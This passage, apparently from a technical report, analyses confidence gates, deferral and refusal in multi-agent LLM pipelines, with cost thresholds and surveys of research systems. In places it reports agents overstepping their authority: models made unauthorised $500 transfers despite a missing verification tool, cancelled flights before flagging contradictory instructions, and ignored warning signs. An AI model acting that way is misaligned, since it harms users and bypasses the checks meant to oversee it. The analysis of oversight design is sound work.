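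An even simpler method, for a builder with very few runs, is to split them into two groups by product and use the share of correct reports in each group as the estimate. Suppose someone has checked 40 of the financial chain's reports. Of the 20 with the highest products, 18 were right, and of the other 20, 11 were right. If a new report has a product of 72% and falls in the lower group, its estimated chance of being right is 55%. With only 20 reports in the group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%.

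## When a downstream agent should refuse to proceed

A financial report with a 55% chance of being right may be good enough to use in an internal draft but not to send to a client. Whether the next agent should use it depends on the consequences of a mistake and of stopping the chain.

### Refusal and its alternatives

A downstream agent refuses when it leaves its step undone because it doubts its input, and reports that it did so and why. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, applies a similar standard. An agent passes only if it withholds the critical action and openly declines or asks for clarification. It fails if it stops silently halfway or acts while voicing doubts. If the Connector silently skipped a doubtful note, the user wouldn't know there was a question to answer.

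Refusal keeps an error from spreading but doesn't correct it, so a builder usually combines it with another response:

| Response | What happens | Effect on the rest of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent leaves its step undone and reports why | Later steps wait, or run without this output |
| Retry | The upstream agent runs again | The chain continues with a new output, which may repeat the mistake |
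| Verify | An agent or program looks for more evidence | The chain waits, then continues or refuses |
| Ask for clarification | The agent asks the user for missing information | The chain waits, then the same agent continues |
| Defer | A person or stronger model takes the decision | The chain continues with their decision |
| Roll back | The system undoes finished steps | The chain restarts from an earlier point |

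*Responses to a doubtful upstream output.*

Retrying is the easiest response to automate, but if the Sorter misread a note because it lacked context, a retry will probably repeat the mistake. Retries also need a limit. In *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking agents' work, each level of checks can reject an output only a fixed number of times. After that, the system abstains and reports which level failed.

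Rollback depends on what the chain has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those the system can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither undo nor compensate for. The Connector can delete a link, but an agent that has emailed a wrong invoice can only send a correction.

A refusal doesn't have to stop the whole run. The Connector can set one note aside and link the other 99. If the system saves its state after each step, as *AgentSPEX* (2026) describes, a run that does have to wait can resume once someone has settled the question.

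### A threshold from costs

The simplest rule for stopping compares two expected costs. Suppose an output is wrong with probability p, an undetected error costs L, and a review costs c and always finds and fixes the error. Going ahead costs pL on average and stopping costs c, so the agent should stop when:

p > c/L

If a review counts as a loss of 5 and an undetected error as a loss of 100, the agent should stop when the chance of error exceeds 5%. The note about tile suppliers has a 49% chance of being in the wrong folder, so the average loss from going ahead is 49, and the Connector should stop. It should go ahead with a note that has a 1% chance of being in the wrong folder, even though about one such note in 100 will be wrong.

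Lin and colleagues trace this rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. In Chow's version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and λ for declining, so the classifier should answer only if its most likely answer has at least a 1 − λ probability of being correct.

The rule needs the cumulative chance of error. The Connector's local confidence of 98% in its links implies a 2% chance of error, which would pass a 5% threshold, although the links have only about a 50% chance of being right. The rule also needs calibrated estimates. In Sánchez's harder condition, 19% of GPT-5.6-sol's most confident answers were wrong. At the costs assumed here, letting those answers through would cost 19 each on average, nearly four times the cost of a review.

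The threshold for stopping rises if the next step is easy to undo. If finding and removing a wrong link means a loss of only 10, the Connector should stop only when the chance of error exceeds 50%. But this assumes that someone notices every wrong link. If users notice 90% of them and the rest cause a loss of 100 each, the average loss is 19 and the threshold is 26%. If users notice only half, the average loss is 55 and the threshold falls to 9%. A reversible action therefore needs almost as strict a threshold as a permanent one if its errors tend to go unnoticed.

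### Reviewers who make mistakes

If the reviewer makes the decision from scratch and is wrong with probability e, stopping has an expected cost of 5 + 100e, so the agent should stop only when p exceeds 5% + e. If e is 10%, the threshold rises from 5% to 15%. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the same form for the cost of deferring a decision, a weighted expert error plus a fixed charge.

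A reviewer's error rate usually varies from case to case. The user knows whether they are renovating a kitchen, so they might be wrong about the tile note only 1% of the time. Another note might also have a 49% chance of being in the wrong folder but consist of abbreviations the user no longer remembers. If the user would be wrong about that note 45% of the time, the expected loss is 50 from asking and 49 from going ahead. The Connector should ask about the tile note and go ahead with the abbreviated one without asking.

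Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning to defer. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained models to account for the strengths and weaknesses of the person or system deciding next. These models were more accurate at every rate of deferral than models that had learned only when to reject a case.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train such a system from samples of the expert's decisions. The method treats "defer" as one more possible answer, much as the Sorter could have "ask the user" on its list of folders. According to Lin and colleagues, the paper also shows that common training objectives based on confidence can miss the best policy even with unlimited data. A builder who sends the least confident cases to a person may therefore send some of the wrong ones.

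### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, an early rule for language-model agents that determines when a robot should ask a person what to do. In one example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

KnowNo works in four steps:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
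2. The model chooses among the five as in a multiple-choice question, and its probability for each letter becomes that option's score.
3. Conformal prediction, described in the previous section, keeps every option that scores above a cut-off set on labelled examples.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose among them.

The builder sets a target success rate, which the method guarantees if new situations resemble the labelled ones and the person always answers correctly. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues set the cut-off using the lowest score from each labelled run, as in the joint guarantee described earlier.

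In a test with a real robot arm that sorted toy food, the robot completed 74% of tasks using KnowNo, against a target of 75%. It completed 38% when it never asked for help. With KnowNo, it asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method with equally good plans asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. KnowNo reduced the requests for help, but a person still had to be available in nearly every trial.

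The guarantee holds even when the model's confidence scores are poor, because the robot then asks for help more often. In tests based on a kitchen task, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with the language model PaLM-2L and in 86% with GPT-3.5.

KnowNo controls how often the robot fails, whereas Chow's rule also considers how much harm each failure does. Under KnowNo, the Sorter would ask about two plausible folders even if a misfiled note did almost no harm. Its questions take little effort to answer, though, because the person sees a short list of options.

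### When stopping no longer helps

Two runs with the same chance of failure can call for different decisions. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two runs that both have a risk score of 0.82. A stronger model could still rescue the first, so handing it over is worthwhile. The second will fail whichever model takes over, so it is better to quit.

They argue that the decision should depend on the intervention advantage:

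A = Q(intervene) − Q(continue)

Each Q is the expected value of the outcome after that choice, including costs. In the example with the fallible reviewer, A = 100p − 5 − 100e, which gives 49 − 5 − 1 = 43 for the tile note and 49 − 5 − 45 = −1 for the note with the abbreviations.

Zhang and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and tried every action available there. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and no cut-off on the score separated the two groups. Recalibrating one confidence score reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions, because it left the order of the cases unchanged.

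The researchers then trained the same kind of predictor on the same features to predict the value of intervening instead of the chance of failure. The average loss compared with the best choice in hindsight fell from 0.51 to 0.09. The improvement was much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was for the same model to check its own answer. Training requires runs that the builder can replay, and collecting outcomes with and without the intervention roughly doubled the cost of each case.

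The objection is weaker for a fixed chain with a reliable reviewer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the intervention always succeeds, the chance of failure is enough to make the decision. Chow's rule relies on the same assumption. The user can nearly always say where a recent note belongs, so a risk threshold should work well for recent notes. It will work less well if the gate sends doubtful cases to another model that may be just as likely to get them wrong.

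Intervening can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) had a second model predict whether an agent would fail. If the predicted risk was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. The second model predicted failure accurately, with an AUROC of 0.94, yet on HotpotQA the interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%.

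Suppose the agent fails in a share p of runs without help, intervention rescues a share r of those, and it ruins a share d of the others. The success rate changes by:

p·r − (1−p)·d

Intervening in an agent's runs raises its success rate only if p > d/(r+d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those runs that intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it causes to fail. In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for intervention to help. It failed 89% of the time, and intervention did help slightly. In the full test, the best version of the intervention raised the agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

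These interventions resemble a retry more than a refusal. A Sorter that has to reconsider a correct folder may change it to a wrong one. If the Connector instead leaves the note where it is and a careful user reviews it, d is close to zero, and a false halt takes only the user's time.

### Just before an irreversible step

Some steps make an error much more expensive to fix. Suppose an error in the financial chain costs 5 to fix after the Researcher, 10 after the Analyst, 15 after the Writer and 100 once a client has the report. If the chance of error is 10%, delaying a review from after the Researcher to after the Writer adds 1 to the expected cost. Delaying it until the client has the report adds another 8.5.

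Waiting also has advantages, because a later agent may find evidence that settles the doubt, and a late review also covers mistakes by the Analyst and Writer. If new evidence made half of the reviews unnecessary, waiting until the Writer had finished would save 2.5 in reviews and add only 1. Stopping is therefore most useful just before the report goes out. But false figures become harder to find as agents rewrite them, so a review at that point needs the Researcher's confidence record and sources as well as the finished text.

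Lin and colleagues describe this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting brings more information but risks an irreversible action. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) studied deferral in this kind of setting. A small model proposes each action, and a larger model chooses instead if the small model's uncertainty is above a threshold. Unlike KnowNo, this method doesn't need a person or a score for every possible action.

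The larger model took over about 15% of the decisions. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-80B succeeded in 68.3% of episodes alone and 80.8% with help from GPT-5.2, which succeeded in 78.3% by itself. Handing over steps at random also raised the success rate, to 77.0%, so most of the gain came from using a stronger model some of the time, and less from choosing the right moments.

Piatrashyn and colleagues also found that the average uncertainty of the words in the chosen action predicted wrong steps better than that of the words in the reasoning before it, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.60. A gate should therefore probably use the agent's confidence in the command it is about to issue.

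Their system applies the same threshold to every step, including actions it can't undo. A builder could set stricter thresholds for those actions. Agents don't seem to be more careful before them on their own. Liu and colleagues found that models held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. In one case, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

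### The price of many gates

Each gate stops some correct outputs, and these false halts add up. If each of ten gates stops 5% of correct runs and the halts are independent, the share of correct runs that stop at least once is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The share of correct runs stopped ranges from 5%, if all the gates stop the same runs, to 50%, if no two gates stop the same run. Gates that use the same confidence record will probably overlap a lot, but then the later ones catch few new errors. To keep the total at 5% with independent gates, each gate could stop only about 0.5% of correct runs, so it would miss more errors.

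Gates can be worth using even if they falsely halt 40% of correct runs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain an error, the gates catch every error, and a run resumes after each review. Because a run can halt more than once, the 900 correct runs produce 450 false halts, and about four in five reviews find nothing wrong. At 5 each, the 550 reviews cost 2,750 and prevent errors that would have cost 10,000. But if each error costs only 19, as in the example of the links, the reviews cost more than the 1,900 they save.

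This calculation assumes that reviewers stay attentive. People who see mostly false alarms may start to approve outputs without reading them, which is known as alarm fatigue. If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, reviewing is worthwhile only when p exceeds 5%/(1−m). For a reviewer who misses 80% of errors, the threshold is 25%. In the example with ten gates, such a reviewer would prevent errors worth only 2,000, which is less than the reviews cost.

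If people complain about halts, a builder can safely reduce the workload by removing gates before steps that are easy to undo, while keeping the strict gate before the irreversible step. Loosening the threshold for every gate would weaken that one too. Even a strict rule can fail if people don't follow it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the example of a pilot who continues an unstable approach when the rules require another attempt at landing.

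Intervening too often can harm automated systems. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a controller that intervened on 93% of occasions lowered an agent's overall score by 0.071, while one that intervened on 23% raised it by 0.034. Across nine decision rules, more frequent intervention was associated with worse performance (correlation −0.77), though this doesn't prove that frequency was the cause. The interventions changed an agent's actions, so these results don't measure the effects of fatigue on human reviewers.

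A statistical method can limit false halts over a whole run instead of at each gate. The system starts with a balance of one imaginary unit and bets some of its balance at each step that the run is going wrong, at odds that would be fair or worse if the run were correct. In a correct run, the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however many steps there are. Halting at 20 units therefore stops at most 5% of correct runs.

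Lin and colleagues consider it an open problem to construct valid bets for agents, whose actions influence the evidence they see later. *Learn then Bet* (2026) has since proposed stopping rules of this general kind with guarantees on false interventions, but not on what happens after the system intervenes.

### Who makes the decision

The downstream model can read the confidence record and decide whether to stop, or ordinary code can block the step. A model can consider the reason for the doubt and recognize, for example, that doubt about a note's date doesn't affect the note's links. But it may also read the warning and proceed anyway.

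Tests of warning signs other than confidence metadata suggest a serious risk that downstream agents will proceed when they should refuse. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave models pictures of real scenes and 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given, such as a request for an object that wasn't there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back in only 39.0% of cases, and a model designed to plan for robots did so in 16.5%. When an instruction could refer to several objects, the models held back 2.6% of the time on average and usually picked one. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 less likely to hold back.

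Explicitly prompting the models to abstain when appropriate raised the abstention rate from 18% to 91% for the robot planner and from 15% to 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But every instruction in the test called for abstention, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The results don't show how many reasonable requests the models would refuse under the new prompt.

*AgentAbstain* pairs each task the agent should refuse with a nearly identical one it should complete, so an agent that always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and refused 59.1% of those they should have refused.

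In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned evidence of it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and neither test used confidence records, but there is little reason to expect a field marked "low" to be much harder to ignore than a missing safety check.

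Lin and colleagues point out that this behaviour doesn't have to come from bad calibration. A model may produce a useful sign of doubt that doesn't affect what it does next. Fixed code can act on that sign when the model doesn't. In *VReAct*, the controlling program enforces the result of each check, so the model can't treat it as advice. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a similar checkpoint that blocks a tool call if the agent lacks necessary information, verification or authority.

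The code has to run its check before the step executes. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) distinguishes checks during execution from checks on an agent's claim to have finished, which come too late to prevent anything the agent did along the way. Code also applies its rule rigidly, so it will stop a harmless step if the builder chose the wrong field or threshold.

A builder can divide the decision between code and the agent. In the note-taking crew, code could prevent the Connector from adding links to any note whose risk is above the threshold until the doubt is settled. The Connector could read the reason for the doubt and choose whether to check the list of current projects or ask the user.

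## Systems that stop or reroute on low upstream confidence

Carmakers have to show which system requirement each software requirement comes from, which component implements it and which test covers it. *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* (Essam, Wael and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of agents that writes these records and keeps later agents from building on weak records. This safeguard closely resembles the gate that the GitHub issue proposes for the note-taking crew.

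### Links with a confidence score

Five agents work in order on a shared graph whose nodes are requirements, components and tests. The Requirement Agent writes the requirements, the Architect Agent designs components, the Traceability Agent checks links and adds new ones, the Test Agent writes tests, and the Analysis Agent reports gaps and conflicts. Each link between nodes has a confidence score from 0 to 1, a written justification, the name of the agent that created it and a status.

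Some links get two scores. The Requirement Agent gives the first when it derives a software requirement from a system requirement and links the two. The Traceability Agent gives the second later, from its own assessment. A semantic search picks about ten candidates for each requirement, and a language model judges each one on coverage, specificity, shared terms and contradictions. The model returns a yes or no, a score and a reason.

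The system creates a link only if this score meets a threshold, so later agents can't build on a link that scores below it. The system automatically confirms links that also meet a stricter threshold and sends the other links it creates to an expert.

If a link's two scores differ by more than 0.5, the system adds a conflict to the graph and attaches it to the affected documents. An engineer can then resolve the conflict or accept the risk. This rule is loose, since scores of 0.95 and 0.50 would not count as a conflict. Another rule flags a software requirement that has good links to two system requirements on unrelated subjects, because the software requirement probably needs splitting.

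### What the gate removed

Essam and colleagues tested their method on 535 documents from six car subsystems, such as emergency braking and battery management, whose correct links people had already validated. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of created links that are correct) with recall (the share of correct links the system finds). Their method scored 0.769, compared with 0.707 for the similarity search alone, 0.669 for the language model alone and 0.349 for matching words.

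They then removed the gate on five of the subsystems. Each graph started with 43 links on average. The chain added 21 links with the gate and 105 without it, but these counts don't show how many of the extra links were wrong. A separate test of different thresholds does:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Links for expert review, per subsystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 90% | 112 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 89% | 63 |
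| 0.7 | 78% | 82% | 23 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 65% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 34% | 0 |

*Results from Essam and colleagues, averaged over five subsystems.*

These averages imply that a threshold of 0.7 removes about 90% of the wrong links and 9% of the right ones. The corresponding AUROC is roughly 0.96, far higher than most figures for stated confidence in earlier sections.

One reason is that the score measures how strong the match is more than doubt. The model's instructions reserve scores above 0.9 for a clear and direct match, 0.5 to 0.69 for a partial one, and those below 0.3 for no meaningful relationship. A score of 0.1 can therefore indicate high confidence that there is no link. Many of the candidates were probably easy to reject, whereas the Sorter's 51/49 choice is between two folders that both fit.

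The evidence for the conflict rules is weaker. The system found all ten conflicts in four subsystems without a false alarm, but the researchers chose its settings using those same ten conflicts. All ten also came from the rule about unrelated subjects. The researchers set the 0.5 limit for disagreement between two scores by judgement and didn't test other values.

They also didn't measure whether the gate led to better tests or components, or how much computing time it took. The review work is substantial, since only 34% of the paths through the graph counted as complete once the system took conflicts into account.

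### Looking things up when uncertain

ChatDev is a simulated software company in which agents with roles such as programmer and tester design, write and test a program in turn. *UA-ChatDev* (Ogunsusi, Qian and Dong, 2026) adds an uncertainty check between subtasks. If the uncertainty score for a response is above a threshold, the system searches the web and gives the agent the results before work continues, but it never stops the chain.

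Each subtask has its own threshold, set so that 90% of past responses that led to working code fall below it. About one good response in ten should therefore trigger an unnecessary search. Ogunsusi and colleagues don't report how often searches happened.

The test used 1,200 descriptions of small programs. The quality score multiplies completeness, the ability to run, and similarity to the request.

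| Model | Programs that run | Quality | Quality of original ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.4% → 84.0% | 0.557 → 0.596 | 0.395 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.9% → 85.9% | 0.578 → 0.649 | 0.395 |

*Without the uncertainty check → with it, from Ogunsusi and colleagues.*

The new system had most of its lead over the original ChatDev even without the uncertainty check, so something else in the new set-up must explain most of that lead. The original also produced more programs that ran, at 88.0%. With Qwen, the new system used 76% more tokens than the original and took about twice as long. Token use and running time aren't given for the version without the check, so the check's share of these increases is unknown.

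The uncertainty formula is also a problem. For a response of n tokens with log-probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is:

zₖ = exp(pₖ) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ)

u = −log((1/n)·Σ zₖ)

If the sum over j covers the tokens of the response, as the notation suggests, the z values add up to one, so their average is 1/n and u is log n. The score would then measure only the length of the response, and the system would search the web after long answers. When a subtask has fewer than 50 good examples, the threshold is 0.5, which every response of two or more tokens would exceed. The software may work differently from the printed formula, but the results are weak evidence that token probabilities can identify doubtful handoffs.

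### Asking the worker again

*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) presents HASSUM, which uses a lead agent instead of a fixed chain. The lead agent gives questions to worker agents and decides whether to build on their answers. For each answer, the system samples the worker four more times and calculates semantic entropy, described earlier, and semantic density, which is the average similarity between the samples and falls when answers are vague.

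The lead agent accepts an answer if its density is at least 0.8 and its entropy at most 1.1. Otherwise it usually rewords the question, tries another worker or consults several.

The entropy limit is lenient enough that the system accepts an answer even when five samples have three different meanings. Two pairs of matching answers and one that differs give an entropy of 1.05 (using natural logarithms), which is within the limit.

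| Test | Without the scores | With the scores |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 70% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 19% | 41% |
| JailbreakBench (disguised harmful requests) | 25% | 61% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47% | 55% |
| MuSR (long deductions) | 73% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro Law | 56% | 55% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue (combining several facts) | 55% | 45% |
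| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 68% | 54% |

*Accuracy of the system, from Knowlton and colleagues.*

The losses on MuSiQue and HotpotQA matter as much as the gains. On those datasets, asking again corrected few errors and turned many right answers into wrong ones, much like the interventions in the previous section that ruined successful runs.

Knowlton and colleagues don't report an overall rate of intervention. The spread of entropy scores on StrategyQA suggests that the entropy limit alone flagged between a quarter and a half of the small workers' answers. Each answer also required five samples instead of one. In one case the lead agent went through six rounds before accepting the "no" that the workers had given from the start.

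One StrategyQA question is whether the founder of the University of Pittsburgh had much in common with the television judge Judith Sheindlin. With only the density score switched on, the worker named the wrong founder, Andrew Mellon, and scored 0.65. The lead agent queried the worker again and got another answer based on a false assumption about the founder, which scored 0.803, just enough to pass. With only entropy switched on, the same mistake passed on the first attempt.

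Consistent mistakes like this can be even harder to notice with a stronger model. When GPT-5.4 replaced the small workers, the system still got 22% of the questions wrong. GPT-5.4's average entropy was 0.06, so at most about 5% of its answers could have exceeded the entropy limit.

### Passing doubtful cases up a chain of reviewers

Companies often have a written procedure for sending difficult cases to the legal or risk team. In *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, Joshi and Rudow (2026) turned such a procedure into a set of GPT-5 agents that judge whether a chatbot's replies about self-harm are safe. A Worker Agent judges each reply first. A Triage Agent sends unclear cases to a Risk Agent or a Legal Agent, and cases that remain unclear go to a person.

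Each agent judges a case one, three or five times, answering "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain" each time. The majority answer determines whether the agent labels the case or passes it on. This method was compared with a single agent on 112 replies.

| | Single agent | Chain, 1 sample | Chain, 3 samples | Chain, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Cases sent to a person | 17.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
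| Unsafe replies labelled safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Safe replies labelled unsafe | 14.8 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Time | 18 s | 12 s | 42 s | 84 s |

*Averages over five runs, from Joshi and Rudow.*

The gain in accuracy is smaller than it looks because, judging from the figures, a case sent to a person counts as wrong. Among the cases the systems labelled themselves, the single agent was right about 83% of the time and the chain 87% to 88%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from sending fewer cases to people. A hospital might not want that if the chain also lets through more unsafe replies, although the differences in unsafe replies are too small to be sure that it does.

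Accuracy was highest with one sample per agent, when there were no votes to compare and the only sign of doubt was an agent answering "uncertain". But with three or five samples, nearly all the unsafe replies that the chain labelled safe had received mixed votes, so a rule stricter than a simple majority could have sent them to a person.

### Halting between stages

CHARM, a system that Mishra (2026) describes in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, can halt a chain after any stage. It watches a pipeline of five stages, from wording a search query to writing the final answer, and combines three alarm scores between 0 and 1:

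score = 0.4·E + 0.4·D + 0.2·C

E measures whether a stage's output conflicts with the retrieved evidence, D whether its meaning has drifted from earlier stages, and C whether the model's confidence looks abnormal. The system halts if the total reaches 0.55. C contributes at most 0.2, so it cannot halt the chain alone.

Unlike an ordinary gate, the confidence monitor also raises an alarm when confidence is more than 0.15 above the level that earlier stages suggest, because a sudden rise may be a sign of confidence laundering. Mishra planted some errors of this kind in the test by deleting words such as "possibly".

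On HotpotQA questions with planted errors, the confidence monitor by itself caught 38.3% of the errors, and the evidence check caught 61.2%. Adding the confidence monitor to the other two checks raised the detection rate from 79.4% to 86.1% and the false alarm rate from 5.0% to 5.2%. Across four sets of questions, the complete system caught 89.4% of errors, wrongly halted 5.3% of clean runs, and delayed each stage by about 0.2 seconds. It also flagged 38 of 50 failures that occurred without a planted error.

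After a halt, CHARM can search again, query an independent model, roll back or apply a separate confidence gate, which checks the output further if confidence is too low. The gate resolved 74.1% of the errors it handled, while the other responses resolved 88.4% to 95.2% of theirs. The gate added the least overhead, at 0.04 seconds per stage, whereas the independent model doubled the amount of computation. The responses may have handled different kinds of errors, so the comparison is approximate.

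Some companies say they use simpler gates. In a talk promoted by Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, practitioners describe a pipeline with two agents, one that analyses and one that transforms. Each output must have a fixed set of fields with specified data types (a typed contract), and the pipeline stops when certainty falls below a threshold. The description doesn't report accuracy or how often the pipeline stops, so it shows only that practitioners have built such a gate.

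### Agreement between models as a trigger

A system can also check whether other models agree with an agent's output instead of relying on the agent's stated confidence. *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song et al., 2025) presents SeqCV, which runs subtasks in order and checks the text after every few tokens. It keeps a passage only if several different models consistently support it. Otherwise it discards the passage and splits the subtask into smaller ones. Its accuracy was up to 30% higher than that of existing agent systems.

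Agreement has an obvious advantage when an agent is confidently wrong, as the Sorter was about the book club, because a different model might choose another folder. How often this works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If two models are each wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability:

p² + ρ·p(1−p)

With p = 10%, both models would be wrong in 1% of cases if their errors were independent. At the average correlation of 0.43 from Sánchez's test, this rises to 4.9%, or to 2.9% with the corrected correlation of 0.21. The check would still catch some of these cases, because two wrong models don't always give the same wrong answer.

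*MAVERICK* (Dong, Yao and Dong, 2026) proves that a group of agents can reduce missed errors without raising more false alarms, but only if the agents' errors are independent given the correct verdict. It gives the agents different evidence and criteria, which is probably more effective than adding copies of one model with the same prompt.

Agreement works best on small steps with answers that are easy to compare. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses votes on each step to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. If each vote has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three votes would be wrong about 300 times in a million steps on average, and a majority of seven about 0.3 times. A paragraph of financial analysis is much harder to vote on, because two good paragraphs can differ in many ways.

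The models should also answer before they read one another's work. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that stated confidence rose by about 10 points, to nearly 90%, during discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and by about 6 points in those that ended in a right one. Agreement reached through discussion may be no more reliable than the confidence of a single agent.

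Stated confidence is still useful because it takes little compute to obtain. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence was consistently too high but still helped to rank actions by risk. A builder could use it to choose which outputs to check. *Sherlock* (2025) similarly checks only selected steps, since checking every step would take too much compute, and lets later steps start while a check is still running.

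For a step with a short answer, disagreement between different models is probably the better trigger, provided the models have the evidence they need. If their inputs don't show whether the user is renovating a kitchen, they may all choose Resources for the list of tile suppliers, and the Sorter's own 51% confidence would then be the more useful warning.

### Wrong confidence and missing confidence

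A bad confidence record might do more harm than no record. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested this with MASCAL, a system in which an agent receives another agent's output and confidence, then decides whether to search for more evidence or revise the answer. The test either marked the confidence as unavailable or replaced it with a random number, and left everything else unchanged.

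When the upstream agent's confidence was unavailable, the downstream agent judged the content instead and stayed accurate. Replacing the confidence with random numbers made its results worse. Both changes also made the downstream agent's own confidence less accurate, so an error in one record can spread to the next.

This supports leaving the field empty when an agent's confidence is no better than chance. It also suggests that the real confidence scores added little accuracy in this test, since the agent did about as well without them. They may help more in a chain where the next agent can't judge the content, such as one that passes on only a folder name.

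A model that always reports 98% confidence could mislead in a different way than random confidence scores do. The untrained model in the study already gave poor confidence estimates. Its Brier score on logic and maths was above 0.34, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every answer.

### Separating the signal from the extra work

A system that responds to low confidence usually does extra work, such as a web search or another attempt. If results improve, the extra work may be the cause, regardless of which outputs it targeted. The best test is to compare the system with one that does the same amount of extra work at random moments. The ReDAct experiment from the previous section included this comparison, and the uncertainty signal accounted for only 3.8 of the 12.5 percentage points gained.

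| System | What the experiment changed | What it shows about the signal |
|---|---|---|
| MASCAL | Only the confidence value | Its effect on the next agent's decisions |
| Traceability chain | The threshold for the same scores | Its effect on links, but not on later work |
| CHARM | Whether the confidence monitor was on | Its effect on detecting planted errors |
| HASSUM | The scores and the retries they triggered | Little, because the amount of work changed too |
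| UA-ChatDev | The check and the web searches it triggered | Little, for the same reason |
| Compliance chain | One agent or several, and the number of samples | Little, because the division of work changed too |
| SeqCV | The whole system | Little about agreement by itself |

*What each comparison can separate.*

In HASSUM's results, the retries lowered accuracy on two tests, so extra work does not always help. On StrategyQA, using either score alone was worse than using neither, while using both was best. This could mean that the choice of signal matters a lot, but most configurations ran only once, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

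UA-ChatDev lacks a comparison with a version that searches the web equally often, but after randomly chosen responses. This comparison would be especially informative for UA-ChatDev because the printed formula may select responses by length. The compliance study would need a comparison with a single agent that answers several times and can send cases to the same reviewers.

A builder can run this kind of test on a small scale. In the first section's example, the user reviewed the ten notes tagged "low" and found eight that were misfiled. In ten notes chosen at random, the user would expect to find about two, so using the tags would catch about six more for the same amount of review.
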